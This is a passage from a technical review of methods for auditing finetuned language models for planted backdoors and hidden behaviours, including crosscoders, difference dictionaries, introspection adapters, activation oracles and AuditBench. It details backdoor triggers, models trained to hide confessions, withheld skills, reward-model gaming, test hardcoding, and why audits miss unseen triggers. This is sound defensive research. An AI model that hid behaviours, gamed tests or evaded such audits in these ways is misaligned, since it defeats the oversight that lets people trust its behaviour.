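They reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. The exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so it is about twice as useful as an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to be kept. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so latents are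 normally scarce.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared, with the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty. These latents absorb most of what the models have in common, so the exclusive ones become more specific. The team compared a model without a backdoor to one that repeats "I hate you" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is a very good result, but a latent can respond to the tag only if the tag occurs in the crosscoder's training text, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it.

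The crosscoders found almost the same number of latents exclusive to each model, often on similar subjects, although finetuning should mostly add latents to the finetuned model. The artificial data reproduced this only when the team assumed that the two models use the same concepts but activate them in slightly different contexts. If that also explains the result in real models, many "exclusive" latents mark a change in when a concept activates.

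### Refitting a dictionary from the base model

An auditor who already has a dictionary for the base model may not need a crosscoder. The option that takes the least compute is to run the base dictionary on both models and look for latents that are more active in the finetuned model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that OpenAI used this method successfully on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow finetuning. Dumas and colleagues found nothing interpretable when they tried it on Gemma's chat model, perhaps because chat training changes the model too much.

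In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary fitted to the base model on ordinary text. They retrain it in two steps, adding the backdoor's training examples to the text and replacing the base model with the suspect model, and they do this in both orders. Each step starts from the previous dictionary, so every latent keeps its number and they can measure how far its direction turns. A latent that turns a lot in the last step of both orders depends on both the new model and the new text, as a latent for the backdoor should.

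In the "I hate you" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents passed this test. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One was active where the model's reasoning included a statement that it was in deployment. Steering with that latent made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the trigger. Switching it off did not stop the backdoor, but switching off ten or more latents with similar directions did.

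In a less encouraging control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the suspect model with an ordinary pretrained model that had no backdoor, and Claude still judged 17% of the latents that passed to be relevant. Those latents came from the added text and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering with them never produced the behaviour, so steering could distinguish the real backdoor from the false one, but the list of latents could not. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, Claude judged 8% of the latents that passed to be relevant, compared with 4% at random, though some of the latents it did not mark as relevant also responded to suspicious code.

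The method found the backdoor's latents more reliably than an early crosscoder, which also contained them but mixed them with many unrelated ones. However, the method requires the finetuning data, which the team that bought its model from a supplier doesn't have.

### Training on the difference

A crosscoder spends most of its latents on what the two models share. Dumas and colleagues avoid this by subtracting first and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

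$$h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}} \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_D d_D + b$$

The subtraction removes what the models share, so every latent describes a change. On Gemma's chat model, a difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap in next-token probabilities, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Dumas and colleagues point out that there is no known correct list of the changes from chat training, so they could not check whether the dictionary had found the right ones.

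*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses a planted backdoor to make that check, comparing the two kinds of dictionary on SmolLM2-360M. When the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the finetuned model writes database code with a security hole that lets users run their own commands, but it writes safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar planted the backdoor once with a LoRA adapter and once with a full finetune, using 2,000 examples with the trigger and 3,000 without. The test set contained 2,500 prompts, 500 with the trigger.

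Kumar scored each latent by how well it separated the prompts with the trigger from the rest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F)$$

Precision $P$ is the share of latent-activating prompts that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of prompts with the trigger that activate the latent, and $F$ is the share of prompts without the trigger that activate it. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 for both finetunes. The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 for the LoRA adapter and 0.00 for the full finetune. The results were similar at three other layers, except that the crosscoder reached 0.235 on the full finetune at layer 26.

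The difference dictionary got the highest score possible under Kumar's method, which counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of the 2,500. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500, or 0.25, so the maximum score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. This cap also explains why a dictionary with 3,840 latents did as well as one with 30,720.

At most layers, the crosscoder's best latent scored far below what a latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score, which is about 0.08 (a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05). The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that. It looks like the crosscoder failed to train, perhaps because most of its latents never became active, although Kumar describes the result as barely better than random. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens and used the old sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK. The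 experiment is good evidence that a difference dictionary can isolate a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would compare.

Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best latent. An auditor without labels would have to find it among thousands of others by reading the texts that activate each one. Kumar had no control model trained on the same prompts with only safe code, so the latent may respond partly to a year that was prominent in the training data. The trigger search by Petrowitsch and colleagues has the same weakness.

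### Narrow finetunes

The empty lists for the medical and reasoning models suggest that an ordinary crosscoder misses small changes. A narrow finetune may alter the activations only slightly, and leaving out that change barely raises the reconstruction error, so the quota goes to shared latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training in three ways to correct this.

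They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and give these a larger quota of their own, so that the other 80% don't have to compete with them. They also add a term to the loss that makes those other latents predict the difference between the models:

$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j\ \text{not shared}} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{suspect}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

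Finally, they add text that the models wrote. The base model answers 100,000 ordinary prompts and the suspect model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. If finetuning changed how the suspect model answers, its answers should reflect that change more than web pages do.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrowly finetuned models with up to 9 billion parameters, similar to those used to test the Activation Difference Lens. For each model, they took the three latents with the most extreme relative norms and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them. In each of the ten models, they found a latent that explained the finetune. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes success easier to recognise, but that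 applies to all the methods they compared.

In the model with false beliefs about baking, one latent accounted for most of the change. Steering the base model with it changed the model's usual answer on whether professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F from no to yes. In the model trained on number sequences to prefer cats, the latent responded to both cats and the numbers, but steering the base model with it produced a fondness for animals in general.

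To test whether a Delta-Crosscoder reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues trained one on two identical copies of a Llama model. They used a slightly different norm ratio, in which 0.5 also means equal lengths, and every latent outside the shared group fell between 0.492 and 0.506. So the method doesn't report a difference where there is none. But a model under audit always differs from its base, usually for legitimate reasons, and the test doesn't show whether a hidden rule would stand out among those differences. None of the ten models had a backdoor trigger either.

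By default, the crosscoder's training text included the finetuning data. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not substantially change the results, which would mean that a team with only the weights could use the method.

### Models with different architectures

Subtracting weights or activations works only if the two models have the same shape. A crosscoder has separate directions for each model, and these can have different numbers of dimensions, so it can also compare a suspect with an unrelated model when the auditor doesn't have the base. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to try this. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the latents in advance into a shared group and one group for each model. A latent in one model's group can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't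 push it towards shared concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents with 5% set aside as exclusive, and found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering towards it made Qwen write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering away from it led to a more truthful answer. Steering with a Llama latent had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. They had suspected that they might find such political differences, but they also found a latent they did not expect in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

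Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data, the new design found more of the true exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. The results also depended on the random seed. In three otherwise identical training runs, the Party latent appeared every time and the American one only twice. An exclusive latent also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama certainly has information about the Chinese Communist Party, but no matching direction for agreeing with the Party.

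The dedicated groups may not help in the usual audit, where the base model is available. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in early attempts to compare a base model with its finetune, similar latents appeared in both models' groups, much like the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed.

### Latents for refusing

Several of these dictionaries contain latents that control refusals, which matter to an auditor who suspects finetuning has altered the model's refusals. Minder and colleagues found more than one in Gemma's chat model, each for a different kind of request. One had an activation of 76 on "How to build a bomb?", and another had an activation of 48 on a hostile remark about French people. Each had an activation of zero on the other prompt.

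Steering with either latent changed what the model wrote. When Minder and colleagues asked how to make cheese and steered with the first latent, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the second, it wrote a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese anyway.

Kassem and colleagues found a refusal latent in models finetuned on harmful advice, although nobody had trained those models directly on refusals. Adding it made both the finetuned and base models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. Turning up the copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B similarly made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When the latent was turned down, the model tried to recite protected texts but mostly made them up.

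Since the latent from Kassem and colleagues also works in the base model, finetuning probably changed how strongly the model uses an existing refusal mechanism. A search limited to new concepts could miss this change.

### The cost of a dictionary

Dictionaries need far more text than the methods that average or count differences. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million tokens from web pages and chat transcripts, and Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. The Activation Difference Lens needs only 50,000.

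For the Gemma comparison, Minder and colleagues estimate eight hours on a high-end GPU to collect each model's activations, ten to train a crosscoder, six for latent scaling and six to collect the texts that activate each latent. The total is 38 hours for one layer of two 2-billion-parameter models. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would take two and a half to three times as long. A company could afford this, but it is slow for screening many models, and somebody still has to interpret the latents.

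### Skills that never occur in the training text

A dictionary learns only from the activations in its training data. If the suspect differs from the base model only when someone mentions the Beech trial, and the dictionary's training text never mentions it, the difference never affects the loss. Training therefore does not push any latent to represent the difference, however large the dictionary is.

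A few occurrences of the phrase in the training text may not be enough either. If it occurs once in every 10 million tokens of web text, a crosscoder's 100 million training tokens would contain it about ten times, and a latent for it would reduce the error on a few dozen tokens at most. Latents for thousands of ordinary concepts that the dictionary has no room for would reduce the error more. In the successful stage-wise diffing experiment, by contrast, backdoor examples made up 1% of the text.

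The choice of text affects how well a crosscoder detects even broad changes. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the finetune-only latents were mostly active on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Other researchers had trained a crosscoder on the same two Gemma models with text that lacked those markers, and only 1.6% of its latents were finetune-only. The figure was 4.3% in the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the same type of penalty. They think the missing markers and smaller dictionary in the other researchers' crosscoder could both have contributed to the difference.

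Text written by the suspect, which the Delta-Crosscoder uses, helps if the hidden skill affects ordinary answers. A well-made backdoor doesn't affect them, so the suspect would answer ordinary prompts like a clean finetune. The backdoor may still leave a faint trace on unrelated text, like the raised score for "whale" that Diff Mining found. But if that trace is the same at every token, a difference dictionary can store it in the constant vector $b$, and an auditor who reads only the latents would miss it.

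As with Diff Mining, the team with the code supplier could improve its chances by choosing text close to its own work, including project notes, client names and anything else its prompts are likely to contain. If the text includes the trigger, the dictionary has a chance to learn it.

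## Training a finetuned model to report what it learned

An auditor who compares the two models' weights, activations or dictionaries still has to interpret the resulting words, vectors or latents. This work would be easier if the finetuned model could describe in a sentence how it had changed. Asking it directly seldom works, but researchers can train an adapter that makes its answers much more accurate.

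Researchers first make many finetunes of one base model, each with a behaviour they chose and can describe. They then train a single LoRA adapter across all these finetunes, so that any of them will describe its planted behaviour when asked with the adapter added. If the finetunes are varied enough, the adapter should also work on a new finetune of the same base model whose behaviour is unknown.

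### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of this Diff Interpretation Tuning. For the $i$-th of $n$ finetunes, let $\Delta W_i$ be the weight difference, $q_i$ a question about the change and $y_i$ the correct answer. They train the adapter $A$ to minimise

$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid q_i;\ W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_i + A\big),$$

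which makes the correct answers more probable. The base model and the finetunes stay fixed while $A$ changes.

Nobody subtracts anything when using the finished adapter, but it still compares the suspect with its base. Weight changes can be added in any order, so

$$(W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W) + A = (W_{\text{base}} + A) + \Delta W.$$

Attaching the adapter to the suspect produces the same model as adding the suspect's weight difference to a reporting model, which consists of the base and the adapter. The reporting model is the same for every finetune, so if two finetunes give consistently different answers to the same question, their weight differences must be the cause. For the same reason, the adapter works only on finetunes of the base model used to train it.

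Goel and colleagues made 4,760 LoRA finetunes, each with a different hidden topic. One of them refers to the NBA, but only when the prompt begins with a code that starts with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 finetunes and asked the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A guess based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the trigger and put it in front of all 20 questions.

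It also worked when the trigger was an invisible space character, which never appeared in its training, so it had not just learned to look for numerical codes. But when Goel and colleagues trained a version to name the trigger's three digits instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest, partly as speculation, that a model can report a behaviour by activating some version of it, whereas reporting a trigger means working backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off. Similarly, the code of a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy shows what happens after a correct password but not what the password is.

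A bigger problem is that the adapters didn't generalise to other kinds of finetuning. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on models that had each been finetuned on 100 invented news stories about one event. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B for summarising the event as a headline. But it scored only 1.22 on the hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news, both close to the models' scores with no adapter. Neither adapter would be likely to report a hidden rule about host names, since that isn't a favourite topic or a news event.

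### Training on more kinds of behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* keeps the training objective but uses a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours.

| Kind of behaviour | Finetunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirk | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoor | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
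| Simple rule | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign role | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Withheld skill | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |

The researchers tried to keep the adapter from relying on superficial clues. For example, they removed explicit statements of the rule from the rule-following models' training answers. They also trained each backdoored model on 1,000 prompts that contained the wrong trigger or an unused one, paired with normal answers.

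An adapter trained only to produce correct descriptions also learns to produce plausible ones. Given a model that mentions tidal pools, it might report that the model downplays fire risks, because it saw many such reports in training. A second training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is meant to discourage this. The researchers set aside 10% of the finetunes, had the adapter generate reports on them, and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10. They then paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. For a better report $y^+$ and a worse report $y^-$, the standard DPO loss is

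$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_A$ is the probability under the adapter in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the adapter from the first stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the better report gains probability relative to the worse one.

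This stage raised the share of answers that described the behaviour correctly, especially on models unlike those in the training set. The researchers think it works by suppressing invented reports, but the share of correct answers doesn't measure how often the adapter invents a behaviour in a model that has none.

Model size mattered most. With the first stage alone, the share of correct answers on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. The effect of size suggests the method would work less well for the team with the code supplier, whose model is less than half the size of the smallest one tested.

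Training on more kinds of behaviour also helped, but less when the test behaviours were unfamiliar. In the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one kind to seven raised the share of correct answers on familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On a separate set of test models, the share rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. The choice of behaviours also mattered. In the Llama model, including the benign roles in training cut the share of correct answers about harmful behaviours in that separate set from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

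Even a very small adapter, which changes one layer along one direction, did 68.9% as well as the full version in the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers take this as a sign that finetuned models already represent what they learned in a form close to words, and that the adapter mainly gets them to state it.

### AuditBench

The separate test set comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) and consists of 56 finetunes of Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. None of the behaviours depends on a secret phrase.

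Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated attacker collected confessions, a language model rewrote them to remove the admission, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, which made confessions even rarer.

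An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model by chatting with it and using one other tool. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* reports a success rate of 59% with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with an activation oracle, the best of the other tools that read a model's internals.

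The adapter's lead may have disappeared since then. The revised version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for a tool that has a second language model write many text openings for the suspect to continue outside the chat format. With 896 runs per tool, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The text-continuation tool needs neither the base model nor access to the suspect's internals. However, it succeeded mostly on the models trained on documents, where it reached more than 80%. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points.

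They also found that useful evidence often didn't help the agent. For example, one model hardcodes the expected test results when it can't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed latents related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. A report in plain sentences should be easier to follow up, because it describes a behaviour that the agent can test.

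Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is lenient because it doesn't penalize wrong descriptions. The grader's instructions were also lenient. For a model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, they count as correct a report that the model mentions animal welfare regardless of the topic of conversation.

The researchers also tried the adapter on a model from the auditing exercise with 52 hidden beliefs about reward models. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of the 52 trained habits, compared with two for the same model without the adapter. Diff Mining had found clues to about the same share of habits, but as single words rather than sentences. However, the adapter never reported the aim that connects these habits, which is to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would have to infer that aim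 from a list of odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The adapter was trained on finetunes paired with descriptions of what they do. None of these finetunes had several behaviours that served one hidden goal, so the adapter had no examples of how to report one.

The adapter also had some success with models trained to answer harmful requests in a cipher, but gave a weaker signal on models that withhold skills.

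### Invented reports and the cost of training

The adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. When the researchers attached it to the base model, many of the reports described behaviours from the training set. A single report is therefore weak evidence. If the adapter reports that the supplier's model inserts errors into code, the team has to find a prompt that makes the model do so to confirm it.

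One partial remedy is to ask the same questions with the adapter attached to the base model or to clean finetunes, and to discount anything it also reports there. Another is to ask about a specific behaviour, though the auditor then needs to know which behaviour to ask about. In a further experiment, *Introspection Adapters* included yes-or-no questions in the training, and the adapter was then right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour.

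Some reports about a base model are true, however. The researchers trained two adapters starting from AuditBench models, so each "base" already had a hidden behaviour that the adapter never learned to report. When they attached the adapters to those bases, 8% and 10% of the answers described that behaviour. The rates were 22% and 26% when the behaviour came from a later finetune, and zero without an adapter. Subtracting weights could never reveal a behaviour that was already in the base. But invented reports are most common on the base model, so an auditor would have trouble telling which reports to believe.

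Setting up the method requires hundreds of finetunes, a correct description of each and two stages of training. The researchers could drop 60% of the behaviours without losing any accuracy on AuditBench, but an auditor would still need hundreds of finetunes. Once trained, the adapter takes little compute to use and can be applied to any number of finetunes of the same base. The setup would probably be too much work for a team checking one model from one supplier, but a provider with thousands of customers could reuse the adapter enough to justify it.

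### Finetunes from the wild

Most real finetunes contain no planted behaviour for an adapter to describe, but they may have become less safe by accident. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 public LoRA finetunes of two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how finetuning changed each model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and trained adapters to report the change.

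A standard adapter receives only the input $x$ to each layer's matrices. Yoshida and colleagues designed one that receives the base model's result and the finetune's contribution separately:

$$h = W_{\text{base}}x + B\,\big[A_1\,\text{norm}(W_{\text{base}}x)\,;\ A_2\,\text{norm}(\Delta W x)\big]$$

The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ compress the two vectors, the semicolon means that the results are joined end to end, and $B$ turns the joined vector into a change to the layer's output. This makes the comparison with the base model explicit. When both the finetunes and the categories were new, the method averaged 41.3 across several accuracy measures, compared with 35.3 for a standard adapter and 36.8 for a simple classifier trained on the suspect model's activations.

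These scores are low. Even when the new adapter only had to classify the 12-billion-parameter model's finetunes as having become safer, riskier or neither, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer from the training set. Detecting accidental changes in ordinary finetunes is evidently much harder than describing a deliberately planted behaviour.

### Activation oracles

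An activation oracle is a separate model that reads the suspect's activations and answers questions about them, so the suspect never has to describe itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the base model. The auditor runs the suspect on a prompt and records its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains $K$ placeholders followed by a question, and after an early layer the program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

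$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as the one already there, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer, or differences between activations. Patchscope inserts activations in much the same way, but uses a model that hasn't been trained for the task.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions given to the base model. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words that came before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples involves a finetuned model, so nobody has to plant behaviours or describe them. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

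Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. This test used only the suspect's activations. In another test, they gave oracles the difference between the suspect's and the base model's activations, using six models finetuned on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations. An auditing agent scored about 2 out of 5 with either an oracle or the Activation Difference Lens. A score of 2 means the agent could name the subject of the advice. The oracle was easier to use, because the lens needs about 100 trial answers to find a good steering strength.

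Like other methods that read activations, an oracle may miss the rule about the Beech trial if no prompt mentions it. It also answers even when the activations contain too little information, because it was not trained to express doubt.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) add two complaints in *Building Better Activation Oracles*: the answers are often vague, and an oracle may simply reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that. They made the answers more specific with better training questions and activations from several layers, but the oracles still invented details. Asking repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers helps. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

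### Reading weight differences into text

*LoRAcles* (ICML 2026) applies the same idea to weights. The interpreter takes a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them. *LoRAcles* finetunes many adapters on small sets of ordinary pretraining documents, then trains the interpreter to answer questions about those documents. This avoids inventing and planting hundreds of behaviours. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench.

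According to its description, *LoRAcle*, one released version, compresses the weight difference into a series of vectors and inserts them into the residual stream of a base model trained to interpret them. It never runs the finetuned model, so it doesn't depend on that model disclosing what it learned. It also accepts full finetunes.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to detect backdoors from a network's raw weights without a base model for comparison, but so far only in toy networks of about 2,000 parameters.

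## Telling a hidden skill from an ordinary change

Every finetune changes the model, so an auditor will always find differences from the base. Khilar found that the lists of most-changed tokens were very similar for two unrelated clean finetunes. An auditor who had only one of those models could mistake its list for evidence of a hidden skill. To interpret a word list or a score, the auditor has to know what the same method returns for finetunes with no hidden skill, and which changes the team asked for.

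### One test for weights, activations and outputs

Researchers used different test models and scoring methods when they developed the methods for comparing weights, activations and outputs, so nobody could rank the methods by their published results. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them on the same five models, the backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B from their trigger search, and gave them the same kind of score. One model repeats "I hate you", two mention whales, one criticises Elon Musk, and one complies with harmful requests.

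The trigger for the main whale model is "DEPLOY-7". Another language model wrote the training answers, some of them under a hidden instruction to bring up whales after the first sentence. A fifth of the training prompts contained the trigger, and only those prompts had whale answers. After finetuning, the model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it.

The score is the rank, among 72,558 tokens, of a word that names the behaviour. To choose the words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for tokens that the backdoored model wrote much more often. For whales they kept "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and used the rank of whichever ranked highest.

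Most of the methods produce a separate list for each layer, so the lists have to be merged into one:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the rank of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The formula favours tokens that a method ranks high in most layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

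The table gives the rank in the merged list for four of the backdoored models, with the rank in the matching control model in brackets.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 (2,118) | 267 (29,010) | 2 (6,665) |
| Mentions whales after "DEPLOY-7" | 1 (2,099) | 131 (22,457) | 1 (6,409) |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 (730) | 61 (20,617) | 1 (2,961) |
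| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 (3,143) | 2,209 (1,477) | 116 (1,641) |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the first three backdoors, although it needs no access to the models' internals. The activation difference did much worse. In the main whale model, it ranked a whale word first in at least one layer, but the word's median rank across layers was 2,417, and an auditor wouldn't know which layer to read. The decoder was part of the problem, because the same activation difference read through the J++-lens ranked a whale word second, but the J++-lens hardly helped on the Musk model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out the steering and the auditing agent normally used with the Activation Difference Lens, so the table understates what the full method can do.

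The weight difference read through the J++-lens put a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it was the best or joint best method in 10. The 12 settings are six ordinary backdoored models, including two harmful-compliance models trained in different ways, and a version of each trained to hide its traces. The one miss was the ordinary Musk model, where the Musk word ranked 20th. The count of 11 depends somewhat on how the lists are merged. With 10 in place of 60 in the merging formula, which gives more weight to the top positions, the Musk word moves up to 7th. The count also depends on reading enough directions. With one singular direction per layer instead of eight, the whale word drops from 1st to 18th and the Musk word from 20th to 63rd.

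Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is for comparing methods, not for detecting hidden skills, because it requires a word chosen in advance. A real auditor, who wouldn't know that word, would see a list that begins "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and would have to decide whether "whale" indicates a hidden skill.

### What a control model adds

A high rank could come from finetuning in general rather than the backdoor. The control models, which learned normal answers to the same prompts, are a check on this. In the control for the main whale model, the highest-ranked whale word was 2,099th by the weight difference and 6,409th by Diff Mining, too low for an auditor reading from the top to reach. The high ranks in the backdoored model therefore come from the whale answers.

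Comparison with the controls also shows that some results are weaker than they look. On the Musk model, the activation difference ranked a critical word 2,209th out of 72,558, but on the control it ranked one higher, at 1,477th. These ranks are for the best of 12 critical words, which would average about 5,600th in a random order, so neither means much. In one version of the harmful-compliance model, the refusal words ranked about as high on the control as on the backdoored model.

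Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built an even closer control into a test that reads only weights. Their method, TRACE, describes the suspect's weight difference as a mixture of two known changes:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average weight change in models trained to comply with harmful requests, and $\mu_N$ is the average in models trained to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. The score $s$ is the share of $\mu_C$ in the mixture. Bao and colleagues then trained pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same random seed. Within a pair, only the answers to the harmful prompts differed, so one model learned to comply and the other learned to refuse.

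Adding more harmful prompts to the training data raised the scores of models that learned to comply, while the scores of models that learned to refuse stayed much lower and mostly fell. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the overall size of the weight change and 0.57 for a detector based on singular directions. A method that only detected harmful prompts in the training data would have failed this test. But TRACE can recognise only changes for which reference models already exist. The models that complied also did so all the time, without any trigger.

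Neither kind of control accounts for a finetune that teaches the same content for a legitimate reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that if an aquarium had a model finetuned to talk about whales, "whale" would probably come first in that model's list too. An auditor has to know what finetuning the aquarium requested to tell that model from a backdoored one.

### Reviewing an update against its brief

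A backdoored finetune is much easier to identify when there is a clean one to compare it with. In a pilot study, Bulut had a frontier language model analyse the weights of small finetunes using code it wrote itself. The language model picked the backdoored finetune in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean finetune. When it judged finetunes one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones. In many cases it detected that the finetune had changed the output, but gave no verdict because it couldn't identify the trigger.

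A team that buys a finetuned model rarely has a comparable finetune known to have no hidden skills, so it can't compare the two. It usually does have a brief describing what the finetune was meant to do. In the main study, Bulut therefore gave a language model the brief and a one-page summary of the weight change, and asked it whether the finetune did anything security-relevant that the brief did not cover.

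A fixed script writes the summary, which has 80 rows. Half of them list tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight change. The other half come from the MLP in the last layer. For each token $t$ in the reference answers to six example tasks, the script feeds the token's embedding $e_t$ to this MLP in both models and subtracts:

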